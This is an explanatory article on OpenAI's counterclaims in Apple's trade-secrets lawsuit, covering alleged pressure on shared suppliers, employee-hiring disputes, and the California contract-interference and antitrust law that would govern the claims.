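# OpenAI's November 2026 claims that Apple pressured suppliers and obstructed employee moves

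## What is the dispute, and how did OpenAI come to sue Apple back?

*Apple v. Liu* is a trade-secrets lawsuit that Apple filed, mainly against OpenAI, on 10 July 2026 in the federal district court in San Jose, California (case number 5:26-cv-07078). Apple says that OpenAI used former Apple engineers to get confidential hardware information while preparing to sell its own devices. On 27 November 2026 OpenAI filed counterclaims, which are claims a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same lawsuit. It accuses Apple of taking OpenAI's secrets, pressuring companies that make hardware for both firms, and using its employment practices to keep engineers from leaving for competitors. Apple rejects the accusations.

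### From partners to rivals

Apple and OpenAI were partners two years before the suit. In June 2024 they announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Apple's headquarters for the announcement. The companies still appeared close in 2025, when Elon Musk accused them of illegal collusion, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*.

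By then OpenAI was already moving into hardware. In May 2025 it announced it was buying io Products, a start-up that Apple's former design chief Jony Ive had co-founded, for $6.4 billion. The merger closed that July, according to an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) in a separate case about the "io" name. In January 2026 Apple turned to Google's Gemini models for Siri and its other Apple Intelligence features. Herrera (2026) wrote in *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive's io Products firm* that Apple's partnership with OpenAI had faded over time. Apple says the ChatGPT agreement is a separate matter that it is not challenging in the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*.

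OpenAI's planned products are known only in outline. In an October court filing, OpenAI described them as "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the first will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300, and that people inside OpenAI think it is unlike anything Apple is about to release. That difference supports OpenAI's defence that Apple's secrets would be of no use to it. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's accusations against Apple in November, when OpenAI said its devices threaten to "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf". Both may be true, since a speaker that resembles no Apple product could still draw people away from the iPhone.

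The companies also compete for employees. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring on that scale is not in itself unlawful in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

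### What Apple alleged in July

Apple filed a 41-page complaint against OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. It did not sue Ive. Tan spent 24 years at Apple, ending as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and left for io Products in 2024. He is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu worked at Apple for eight years as an electrical engineer and joined OpenAI in January 2026.

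A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Apple claims that its product designs, testing methods, component technologies, manufacturing processes and supplier relationships are trade secrets. It alleges that Liu failed to return a company laptop, discovered that an authentication flaw still let him into Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of files, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages. JURIST quotes a message in which Liu allegedly told a former colleague about the access and called it "so funny".

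Apple alleges that Tan used its internal project names when he interviewed Apple employees, and that candidates were asked to bring "Actual parts", prototypes and design material to interviews for "show and tell" sessions. The parts allegedly included batteries and main logic boards.

The dispute involved suppliers from the start. Herrera reported that Apple accused OpenAI of using what it had learned about Apple's supplier relationships, and Apple's own terminology, to approach companies in Apple's supply chain. Any contact Apple has since had with those companies about OpenAI could therefore be seen as protecting confidential information or, as OpenAI now alleges, pressuring a competitor's suppliers.

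Apple brought four claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets trade-secret owners sue, and two for breach of contract. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the contract claims are only against the two former employees, so OpenAI faces only the trade-secret claims. Apple wants damages, the return of its information and court orders against further use.

OpenAI disputes Apple's account of both men. It says that Tan interviewed people the way the whole industry does, and that Liu was helping former colleagues who had asked him where to find things they needed for their work. Text messages published by OpenAI show an Apple employee still asking Liu about internal files on 5 March, about two months after Liu had changed employers, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). Another participant in the thread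 called the exchange "highly irregular". The messages support OpenAI's account of who approached whom, but they do less to explain why Liu would have needed to download dozens of files.

### The fight over an injunction

Before returning to court, Apple wrote to OpenAI and offered not to make an urgent request if OpenAI accepted five conditions, which 9to5Mac listed from Apple's filing. OpenAI would have to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, end any continuing use or disclosure, preserve all evidence, allow forensic inspection of devices and accounts, and search its own systems for Apple material. According to Apple, OpenAI agreed to everything except the inspection and the search.

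On 3 August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party until the court decides the case. It also asked for early access to documents and sworn testimony from Liu, Tan and two other OpenAI employees, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The same day, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI replied in a blog post that it neither had nor wanted any of Apple's trade secrets, so an injunction was "completely unnecessary".

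Two days later, on 5 August, OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss, a request to end a claim early because the facts alleged, even if true, would not break the law. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI argued that Apple had neither shown that it owned a protectable secret nor plausibly alleged that any defendant had misappropriated one. OpenAI also called the suit a pretext, an attempt by Apple to "make up for its shortcomings in the market for talent", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

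Apple replied on 19 August, relying partly on OpenAI's statement that its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. Apple argued that when both explanations are plausible, the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a case go forward (MacRumors, 2026). On that view, OpenAI had conceded enough for the case to proceed, because a judge at this stage does not decide which explanation is more likely. The same standard will apply to OpenAI's counterclaims if Apple tries to have them dismissed.

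Both sides filed again on 31 August. OpenAI opposed the injunction and said that Apple could not use "its own sloppy procedures to blame others for its own mess". This was a legal argument as well as an insult, because information is not a trade secret unless its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Apple told the court that OpenAI was destroying evidence. OpenAI also contended that Apple was using the lawsuit to slow a potential competitor and to discourage employees from leaving, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself To Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026). OpenAI made this argument in its defence in August, and three months later it made much the same complaint a ground for suing Apple.

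On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable and called Apple's worries about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reported that Apple got testimony and selected documents, but not everything it had asked for. At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, but he called a forensic inspection of every device and repository holding Apple's secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, said the company would limit itself to a small number of employees, "a few bad apples" rather than 400.

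OpenAI "voluntarily agreed" at the hearing not to use Apple's alleged trade secrets while the case continues, Mendes (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, citing Bloomberg. It also agreed to collect forensic images, which are exact copies of stored data, from the devices of 14 employees, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Neither Bloomberg's account of the hearing nor Reuters's account of the November counterclaims mentions a signed injunction. Whether the court ordered OpenAI to stop or OpenAI offered to matters because a company that breaks an injunction can be in contempt of court.

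Davila's reported orders concern evidence. A further order in late October required OpenAI to give Apple more detail about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Based on these reports, the court had not ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's information. That would change if Davila signed an injunction or wrote OpenAI's promise into an order.

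OpenAI gave up little by making the promise, since by Apple's own account it had accepted the same condition in the summer, before Apple asked for an injunction. The new concession was the copying of the 14 employees' devices, a step towards the inspection that OpenAI had refused. A company can promise not to use material it denies having, so AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reads too much into the pledge when it treats it as close to an admission that OpenAI has the material.

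### What OpenAI filed in November

The counterclaims originated on the same day in October. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI told the court that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple had taken OpenAI files with him. It asked for time to investigate whether Apple had the information or had used it, and for permission to bring counterclaims if so. Apple said that it had policies against using former employers' confidential information and had found no evidence to support the accusation.

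OpenAI filed the counterclaims six weeks later, on Friday 27 November. They went well beyond the returning employee, to Apple's dealings with suppliers and its treatment of staff who leave. The fate of OpenAI's motion to dismiss is unclear. It was still pending before Davila in mid-October, and the fullest Reuters account of the new filing, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026), does not mention it. Under the federal rules, a defendant normally puts counterclaims in its answer to the complaint, and it need not answer while a motion to dismiss is pending. The filing is therefore consistent with OpenAI having withdrawn the motion, but does not prove that OpenAI did so.

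There is similar uncertainty about the shape of the filing. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*, on a small technology site, counts 12 counterclaims in 81 pages. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets*, on another small site, names three kinds of claim:

- theft of trade secrets under federal law;
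- interference with contracts, the civil wrong of deliberately causing someone to break, or disrupting, a contract with another party;
- unfair competition under California law.

Reuters neither lists the counts nor says how many there are. Larger outlets report claims on the same subjects. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* describes allegations of trade-secret theft, unlawful pressure on suppliers and restrictive employment agreements, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Supplier Access, Employee and Trade-Secret Claims Against Apple* (2026) divides the filing in the same way. The three legal labels are therefore plausible, but both they and the figure of 12 counts rest on one minor source. If that figure is right, either some labels cover several counts each or Faisal does not name every count.

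Faisal's list does not name the statute OpenAI invokes under the third label. The obvious candidate is California's main law on the subject, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code and covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The trade-secret counterclaim closely resembles Apple's own case. OpenAI says that the employee, who spent six months with the company, sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files allegedly included images of the hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. He had also seen OpenAI's plans for later products, and OpenAI now suspects that he may have joined to take the documents. Because the employee could have acted alone, OpenAI has to connect the material to Apple to make it liable.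 For this it relies mainly on an allegation from October that he presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies having used him to obtain OpenAI's confidential information. Apple can also question how well OpenAI protected its files, given that an employee could send so many to his own accounts. OpenAI raised the same question about Apple's protection of its files in August.

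These are all allegations. To file a counterclaim, OpenAI only had to describe conduct that would be illegal if it occurred, not prove that it did. The federal rules ordinarily give Apple 21 days to answer the counterclaims or ask the judge to dismiss them, so its deadline would be 18 December 2026 unless the parties agree on more time. The press had reported no ruling on the counterclaims by early December, and a trial is reportedly set for July 2027. Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple before OpenAI filed its counterclaims, and he was speaking only about Apple's request, so the remark does not indicate how he will view OpenAI's claims.

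Apple calls the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance of Apple's lawsuit". It made the same argument in October, and the timing gives it some support, because OpenAI first accused the returning employee a few hours before a hearing that went badly for OpenAI. But the counterclaims could still be sound, and OpenAI had been saying since August that Apple's suit was meant to hold back a competitor. Apple has also denied outright that it tried to suppress competition in making AI devices.

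## What does OpenAI say Apple did to its suppliers?

OpenAI says that Apple is using its buying power to keep companies that make parts or devices for both firms from working on OpenAI's hardware. In its counterclaims, OpenAI accuses Apple of "unlawfully pressuring vendors not to work with OpenAI". Apple allegedly demands to know who works on OpenAI's projects, tries to keep those people off Apple projects, and has used threats to make at least one company give up OpenAI work. Suppliers have allegedly responded by hiding meetings, moving production to nighttime and cancelling plans.

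Most of the detail comes from two accounts. AFP's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets in countersuit* (2026) quotes the filing directly, and Constantin's *OpenAI countersues Apple, accusing it of pressuring suppliers* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported the story first. Two small sites, Faisal's and Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026), add a few details that are not in AFP or Constantin. Those details are weaker evidence of what OpenAI alleged.

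OpenAI does not name any of the suppliers, according to AFP. Gizchina mentions earlier reports that OpenAI's devices might be made by assemblers such as Luxshare, a Chinese company that also builds Apple products, but nothing in the coverage connects Luxshare to the alleged threats. OpenAI has a practical reason to withhold the names, since a public list would show Apple which companies to pressure.

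### What Apple allegedly did

OpenAI's best-reported allegation, as AFP describes it, is that Apple is demanding that suppliers identify their OpenAI projects and the employees assigned to them. In Constantin's narrower version, Apple wants to know the projects and which of the staff on them once worked for Apple. A company worried about leaks has an obvious reason to ask about former employees, who may know its secrets, but less reason to ask about everyone on a competitor's project. Both outlets were paraphrasing a long filing, and either may have simplified it.

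Asking about projects is more intrusive than asking about people, because OpenAI's devices are unreleased and hardware companies normally require suppliers to keep such work secret. If OpenAI did so here, a supplier that answered Apple fully would be sharing confidential information with a competitor and might be breaking its contract. The press reports do not mention any such contract. They also do not give the date of any request, the person at Apple who made it, or the supplier's answer.

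OpenAI also says that Apple acts on what it learns. According to Constantin, Apple tries to keep anyone who has worked on OpenAI products off Apple jobs, which makes suppliers wary of assigning staff to OpenAI. This could deter suppliers even if no one threatened them. A factory wants its best engineers on its largest account, so if a few months on an OpenAI speaker ruled an engineer out of working on the next iPhone, a manager would send OpenAI someone less valuable, or no one.

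The rule could have an innocent purpose, though. Manufacturers that serve competing customers often keep the teams apart, and Apple might want the separation to protect itself. It already faces an accusation that it learned OpenAI's plans from an employee who returned, and would not want a similar one about a factory engineer. AFP does not report the allegation about the rule, and Constantin gives no example of a worker Apple turned away.

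The reports differ on how far Apple went beyond that. Faisal writes that Apple pressed at least one vendor to stop working with OpenAI altogether. Gizchina writes that Apple pressured one or more suppliers "into halting OpenAI work", which would mean the pressure succeeded. The closest claim in AFP's report is that a supplier dropped planned work. Halting work probably means ending an existing arrangement, while a supplier that drops a plan may never have signed anything. The law treats the two differently, and the coverage does not establish which happened or whether all three reports describe the same supplier.

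Faisal also quotes OpenAI as accusing Apple of "coercing and threatening" suppliers. The phrase is weakly sourced, because neither AFP nor Constantin has it. The underlying accusation is better sourced, because AFP quotes OpenAI as saying the supplier dropped its planned work "because of threats from Apple".

Even that quotation is only OpenAI's description of the threats. It does not include who made them, when, what they said or what penalty Apple supposedly had in mind. OpenAI might use the word "threat" for anything from a clear threat, such as an Apple executive telling a factory that it would lose iPhone orders if it built OpenAI's speaker, to a buyer's remark that Apple prefers suppliers without conflicts of interest.

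### What suppliers allegedly feared and did

According to AFP, OpenAI says that suppliers "have expressed fear of losing Apple business". This is only indirect evidence of what Apple did, because a supplier can fear losing a very large customer even if that customer has said nothing. OpenAI is not reported to have said how many suppliers expressed this fear, or to whom.

OpenAI says some of these suppliers moved or rescheduled meetings with it "to avoid Apple seeing them". OpenAI is vague about the other details, including where the meetings were to take place and whether the changes delayed its work.

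One supplier allegedly moved OpenAI's production to the night shift. According to Constantin, it did so to avoid an overlap with Apple work, and the change raised OpenAI's costs. This is the only alleged effect with a reported financial loss, though the reports do not give the amount. The word "production" suggests that the supplier was already working for OpenAI, probably under a contract. It is unclear whether Apple insisted on the change or the supplier made it without consulting Apple.

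The claim about the supplier that dropped planned work is the most useful to OpenAI, because in it OpenAI directly blames Apple for a particular company's decision. It is unclear what the supplier was going to make, how far the plans had advanced, whether OpenAI found a replacement, or how OpenAI knows why the supplier withdrew. If the supplier told OpenAI that Apple was the reason, that may have been true, or it may have been easier than telling a new customer that its order was too small.

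### Why suppliers would worry about Apple

OpenAI accuses Apple of using its "size and wealth to forestall competition", a phrase Gizchina takes from the Financial Times. Apple's size matters to suppliers because other companies make nearly all of its hardware, and its orders can fill whole production lines. A factory that loses an Apple order may have idle machines and workers. Turning away OpenAI, which has not yet sold a device, mostly means giving up possible future orders.

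Apple's wealth matters because it lets Apple pay suppliers in advance. The supplier gets cash to expand or to set capacity aside, and Apple gets an assured share of the output. In November 2005, for example, Apple announced agreements with five makers of flash memory (Hynix, Intel, Micron, Samsung and Toshiba) to secure its supply through 2010, and said it would prepay a total of $1.25 billion. When a buyer reserves that much of a component, a smaller company may find that there is little left or that the price has risen, even if the supplier isn't hostile to the smaller company and Apple never mentions it.

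An advance can also come with limits on whom the supplier may serve. In 2013 Apple agreed to advance about $578 million to GT Advanced Technologies, an American company that was to make sapphire for it in Arizona. GT told investors that it had to maintain a minimum capacity and had accepted exclusivity obligations, while Apple had not guaranteed how much it would buy. GT filed for bankruptcy in October 2014. The case was extreme, but it illustrates how much control a buyer can gain over a supplier through a contract both signed.

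Neither deal had anything to do with OpenAI. The reports on the counterclaims do not say that Apple prepaid any of the unnamed suppliers or has exclusive terms with them. If Apple has such contracts, it could argue that a supplier turned OpenAI away to honor one, not out of fear.

### Threats, contracts or caution

Most of what the suppliers allegedly did could have several explanations. If Apple had reserved a factory's daytime capacity, the factory could run OpenAI's work only at night, and a larger order from Apple might force it to cancel a smaller customer's plans. Reserved capacity would not explain hidden meetings, but an exclusivity clause might, if it barred the supplier from working with OpenAI and the supplier was negotiating anyway.

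Caution about confidentiality could explain the night shift at least as well. A careful factory might make two competitors' products at different hours to keep their staff, parts and drawings apart, whether or not either customer asked. Confidentiality could also explain some of the hidden meetings, because OpenAI has an unreleased product to protect and is unlikely to want Apple employees visiting the same factory to see its engineers or prototypes. But that secrecy would protect OpenAI, while OpenAI describes the suppliers as afraid for their Apple business.

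Threats would explain all of it, including the suppliers' fear, but they aren't necessarily the most likely explanation, since suppliers could have the same fear simply because they depend on Apple. The explanations can also overlap. Apple could have threatened a supplier to get an exclusivity clause, or cited confidentiality as the reason for a demand meant to slow OpenAI down.

Documents could show which of these explanations is right. A message in which Apple's purchasing staff tied future orders to a supplier's dealings with OpenAI would support OpenAI's account. A capacity agreement that Apple signed before OpenAI went into hardware, or a supplier's long-standing rule about separating rival customers, would support Apple's. The press has not reported any such document from either side. The filing is long, so some of the missing detail may be in passages that reporters did not describe.

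Apple's lawsuit is another possible reason for suppliers to be nervous. iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026) warned three days after Apple sued that the case could complicate OpenAI's relationships with suppliers. Once Apple sued, any company working for both firms could expect questions about what it had shared with OpenAI, and possibly a demand for its records. The missing dates therefore weaken the reported allegations, because the lawsuit may fully explain why the supplier moved OpenAI to the night shift if that happened in August, but cannot explain it if it happened in the spring.

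### What Apple says about suppliers

Apple denies trying to squeeze OpenAI out of device manufacturing, according to Gizchina. In the statement AFP quotes, an Apple spokesperson says the case is about OpenAI employees "deliberately stealing, accessing, and using" Apple's confidential information, and does not mention suppliers.

Apple's denial, as Gizchina reports it, is about its aims. Apple could maintain that denial and still admit that it asked suppliers about their OpenAI projects or that it keeps certain workers off its own products. It is not clear from the coverage whether Apple disputes those acts or only OpenAI's account of why it did them.

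A possible reason for asking is the allegation in Apple's July complaint, reported by JURIST, that OpenAI obtained protected hardware information through suppliers. Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, allegedly asked Apple employees to disclose information about Apple's suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Apple's most concrete example is a metal-finishing method that it says OpenAI got a shared supplier to copy, according to Constantin.

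If Apple believed that, it would naturally want to know which of the supplier's workers had learned the method and whether they were now working on OpenAI's devices. It could also reasonably tell the supplier not to use the method for anyone else. This would explain the narrower version of the demand for names, which concerned people who had once worked for Apple. It fits less well with OpenAI's claim that Apple wanted a supplier to give up OpenAI's work entirely, because OpenAI could have its devices made with a different finish.

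Apple could have sought the same information through the court, since parties to a federal lawsuit can subpoena documents from other companies. Subpoenas are slower, though, and much harder to use against factories abroad, including those in China. A direct request avoids both problems, but no judge limits what Apple asks for, and the supplier may be afraid to refuse a customer.

Apple has not proved its supplier allegation either. OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss Apple's case on the day it filed the counterclaims and gave no reason, AFP reported. It is therefore no longer asking the judge to reject Apple's allegations before the evidence is gathered. Both companies may now want testimony from the same suppliers. If the supplier that allegedly copied Apple's metal finish is also one that Apple allegedly threatened, it will be a difficult witness for either side, because it would need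 to defend its own conduct and keep an important customer.

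## When is it unlawful to press a supplier not to work with a rival?

In the United States it is usually lawful to press a supplier not to work with a rival. A company may choose its suppliers, bargain hard with them and stop buying from one for almost any reason, including that it also serves a competitor. The Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), though not for a company trying to create or keep a monopoly. So OpenAI would not win its case just by showing that Apple threatened to move its orders elsewhere unless a factory dropped OpenAI. It would also have to show that Apple disrupted a contract or did something that another law forbids.

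A buyer may ask a supplier for exclusivity. A customer that pays for a factory's new machines has good reason not to want a competitor's products made on them. In California, exclusive-dealing agreements and supply contracts are valid unless they fail the "rule of reason", according to the National Law Review. The rule tests whether a restriction harms competition overall, not just the company it shuts out.

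In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and his social network, X, sued Apple and OpenAI over Apple's alleged favouritism towards OpenAI. Apple replied that it had done nothing wrong in choosing OpenAI over xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk's xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). Choosing its own partner is easier for Apple to defend than interfering with other companies' choice of customers, which OpenAI now accuses it of doing.

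### Disrupting an existing contract

California has two civil wrongs that fit such an allegation. Interference with contract protects agreements a company has already made, while interference with prospective economic advantage protects business it was likely to get. Faisal reports that OpenAI alleged interference with contracts. The coverage does not show whether OpenAI also alleged interference with prospective economic advantage, though that could be among the 12 counterclaims Pritchard counts. The second claim matters because the work that one supplier allegedly dropped was only planned.

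The California Supreme Court set out the elements of interference with contract in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990). Justice Goodwin Liu (2020), in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.*, restated them for the same court. Applied to this dispute, OpenAI would have to prove that:

1. it had a valid contract with a supplier;
2. Apple knew about the contract;
3. Apple acted intentionally to bring about a breach or disruption of it;
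4. the supplier did break the contract, or its performance was disrupted;
5. OpenAI suffered damage as a result.

Apple is normally free to threaten to withdraw its orders, but the threat can be unlawful if Apple uses it to make a supplier break a binding promise. OpenAI would not generally have to prove that Apple's conduct was unlawful in any other way.

OpenAI's best evidence of a contract is the supplier that allegedly moved its production to the night shift, because a factory rarely produces anything without a contract. Apple's alleged demands that suppliers identify their OpenAI projects would help OpenAI show knowledge, because Apple could hardly deny knowing that a supplier was working for OpenAI if the supplier had answered.

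Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant meets the intent requirement if it knew disruption was "certain or substantially certain", even if disruption was not its aim. This could cover Apple's alleged practice of keeping people who have worked on OpenAI products off Apple jobs. Even if Apple adopted the practice only to prevent leaks, a jury could find intent if Apple knew that factories would respond by taking their best engineers off OpenAI's contracts.

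Pressure can be unlawful even if the supplier keeps working with the rival, because the jury instructions cover conduct that makes a contract more expensive or difficult to perform. OpenAI says that the night shift raised its costs. The meetings that suppliers allegedly moved are much weaker evidence of disruption, since moving a meeting may cost nothing.

In *Pacific Gas*, the California Supreme Court also held that Bear Stearns, an investment bank, had not committed interference of either kind by persuading a water agency to ask a court whether it could end a power contract early. Apple could therefore probably encourage a supplier to ask a judge whether it was free to leave OpenAI, which would be very different from making the threats OpenAI describes.

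### Disrupting business that was only planned

California courts used to treat the two civil wrongs as nearly the same. The state's Supreme Court separated them in *Della Penna v. Toyota* (1995) because it did not want companies suing their rivals over conduct that businesses consider normal. Since then, a company suing over lost prospects has had to show that the defendant did something the law treats as wrong apart from the interference.

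In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the same court explained that an act is independently wrongful if a constitution, statute, regulation, the common law or some other "determinable legal standard" forbids it, and that ruthlessness alone is not enough.

To win a claim over the dropped work, OpenAI would first have to show that its relationship with the supplier would probably have brought it some benefit. That should be easy if the two had agreed on a price and ordered tooling, but much harder if they had only discussed the idea. OpenAI would also have to prove that Apple knew of the relationship and committed an independently wrongful act intended to disrupt it, and that OpenAI lost the work and suffered harm as a result.

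The independently wrongful act is the hardest part. Apple is allowed to stop buying from a supplier, so threatening to stop is not by itself independently wrongful. Threatening to break an existing purchase commitment may not qualify either, because a California appeals court held in *Drink Tank Ventures v. Real Soda* (2021) that a breach of contract alone is not enough. Bribery, fraud or defamation would count, but there are no reports that OpenAI accuses Apple of using any of them on suppliers.

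OpenAI has a more promising claim over Apple's alleged demands for information. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law Apple is itself using, it is improper to get a secret by inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy. If a supplier had promised to keep OpenAI's device confidential and Apple pressed it for the details, Apple may have broken that law.

OpenAI would still need to show that the demand led to the lost work, because Apple could learn everything about a project without the supplier dropping it. Apple could also point out that California's trade-secret statute displaces other civil claims based on the same facts as a trade-secret claim. If the interference claim depended mainly on Apple learning OpenAI's secrets, the judge might dismiss it. OpenAI could also try to prove that Apple violated the UCL, which might serve as the independently wrongful act.

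### What the court decided in *Ixchel*

Many business contracts are binding but let either side leave at any time. Until 2020 it was unclear whether disrupting one of these at-will contracts was more like causing a breach or interfering with a prospective business relationship. *Ixchel* settled the question, on facts that resemble OpenAI's allegations.

Ixchel was a small biotechnology company developing a drug for Friedreich's ataxia, a rare disease of the nervous system. In 2016 it made an agreement with Forward Pharma under which Forward would run and pay for clinical trials if they were feasible. Forward could end the agreement at any time with 60 days' notice.

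Forward was also settling a patent dispute with Biogen, a much larger company whose multiple sclerosis drug used the same active ingredient. Biogen agreed to pay $1.25 billion to license Forward's patents and other intellectual property. Under the deal, Forward also had to end its contracts with Ixchel to develop drugs with that ingredient, and could not sign new ones with anyone. Forward gave Ixchel its 60 days' notice, and Ixchel said it could not find another partner.

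Ixchel sued Biogen in federal court, but the judge dismissed the case because Ixchel had not identified an independently wrongful act. Ixchel then alleged that Biogen's deal violated section 16600, the California statute that voids contracts to the extent that they restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The judge dismissed the case again, ruling that section 16600 did not apply outside employment. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court to explain the state's law.

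Justice Liu, writing for a unanimous court, held that interference with an at-will contract requires an independently wrongful act. Manatt's *Claims for Interference With At-Will Contracts Now Require Independently Wrongful Act* summarises the court's reasoning that a company has no legal right to future business under a contract the other side can freely end, so outsiders should be able to compete for that business by any lawful means.

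The court also held that section 16600 covers contracts between businesses, but that judges must assess them under the rule of reason. A restriction on a supplier is therefore not void just because it stops the supplier from serving someone. The court did not decide whether Biogen's deal passed that test, according to Midpage's *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen*.

This is a difficult precedent for OpenAI. Ixchel had a written clause that named it and required its partner, Forward, to leave, which is much clearer than anything the press has reported about Apple's suppliers. Even so, Ixchel had to show not only that Biogen had paid Forward to leave, but also that the deal harmed competition.

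The rule of reason could still favour OpenAI on some facts. If Apple paid for a production line and asked for two years of exclusive use, the agreement might add capacity that would not otherwise exist. But Apple would find it much harder to justify a supplier's promise never to build a device for any AI company if Apple had invested nothing in return.

### The same threat under two contracts

Suppose a factory has agreed to make 500,000 speakers for OpenAI over two years and has no right to end the agreement early. An Apple purchasing manager who knows about the agreement writes to the factory that Apple will place its next earbud order elsewhere unless the factory stops working with OpenAI. The factory then cancels OpenAI's order.

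OpenAI would have a strong claim. It would need the contract, the manager's message, proof that the message made the factory cancel, and evidence of its losses. Horvitz & Levy's *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc. (2020) 9 Cal.5th 1130* (2020) explains that no independently wrongful act is needed when the contract is for a fixed term, so OpenAI would not have to show that the message itself broke any law. Apple could argue that it was free to move its earbud order, but it used that freedom to get the factory to break its contract.

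Now suppose OpenAI buys the speakers through a series of purchase orders, and the factory can end the arrangement on 30 days' notice. The manager sends the same message. The factory gives notice, finishes the orders it has already accepted and takes no more.

OpenAI might lose just as many speakers, but the evidence that was enough under the fixed-term contract would not be enough here, because the factory did what its contract allowed and Apple threatened only what it had a right to do. OpenAI would have to show an independently wrongful act. It might be able to if the manager had also made the factory hand over OpenAI's confidential drawings and this had caused the factory to leave, or if Apple and the factory had signed an exclusivity agreement that failed the rule of reason.

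OpenAI would have a stronger claim if the factory stopped halfway through an order it had accepted. The factory might then be breaching its contract for that order, even though it was free to refuse the next one. OpenAI could claim interference with the unfinished order, though probably not with all the business it had hoped for.

Hardware companies often sign a general agreement that sets the terms but guarantees no volume, then place separate purchase orders. If OpenAI buys this way, it could have to prove an independently wrongful act for most of the business it says Apple disrupted. The press reports do not describe the terms of any of OpenAI's supply contracts.

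### What an antitrust claim would require

None of the press reports on the counterclaims mentions an antitrust claim. Faisal's list does not include one, and neither does the Reuters report in Claims Journal. OpenAI may still have made one, since no outlet has published a full list of the counterclaims, but reporters would probably have noticed an accusation of illegal monopolisation against Apple.

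Some of OpenAI's language sounds like an antitrust argument. According to *OpenAI стверджує, що Apple тиснула на постачальників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article apparently based on Bloomberg's report, OpenAI argues that Apple cannot lawfully use its power over suppliers and engineers to shut out competing buyers and employers. OpenAI could make that argument under the UCL without bringing a separate antitrust claim.

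OpenAI would have good reason to avoid an antitrust claim, because antitrust law protects competition in a market and OpenAI would have to prove more than its own losses. The main federal law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also forbids monopolising a market or trying to. An agreement can be illegal even if one side gave in to a threat. The Clayton Act also restricts exclusive dealing, but its rule is aimed at sellers who impose conditions on their customers, and here Apple is the customer.

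OpenAI would first have to define the market. One possibility is the market for manufacturing, in which Apple and OpenAI compete as buyers. The amount Apple buys from factories that could make OpenAI's products would matter more than its total size. Another factor would be whether those factories have enough other customers to resist Apple's demands. Amazon, Google and Samsung also need factories to make consumer electronics.

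OpenAI would then have to show that Apple had closed off a substantial share of the supply. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld a 20-year exclusive contract that covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market. In *Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco* (1997), the Ninth Circuit allowed exclusive terms that affected about 38% of a market for fuel pumps, partly because distributors could end their agreements on 60 days' notice.

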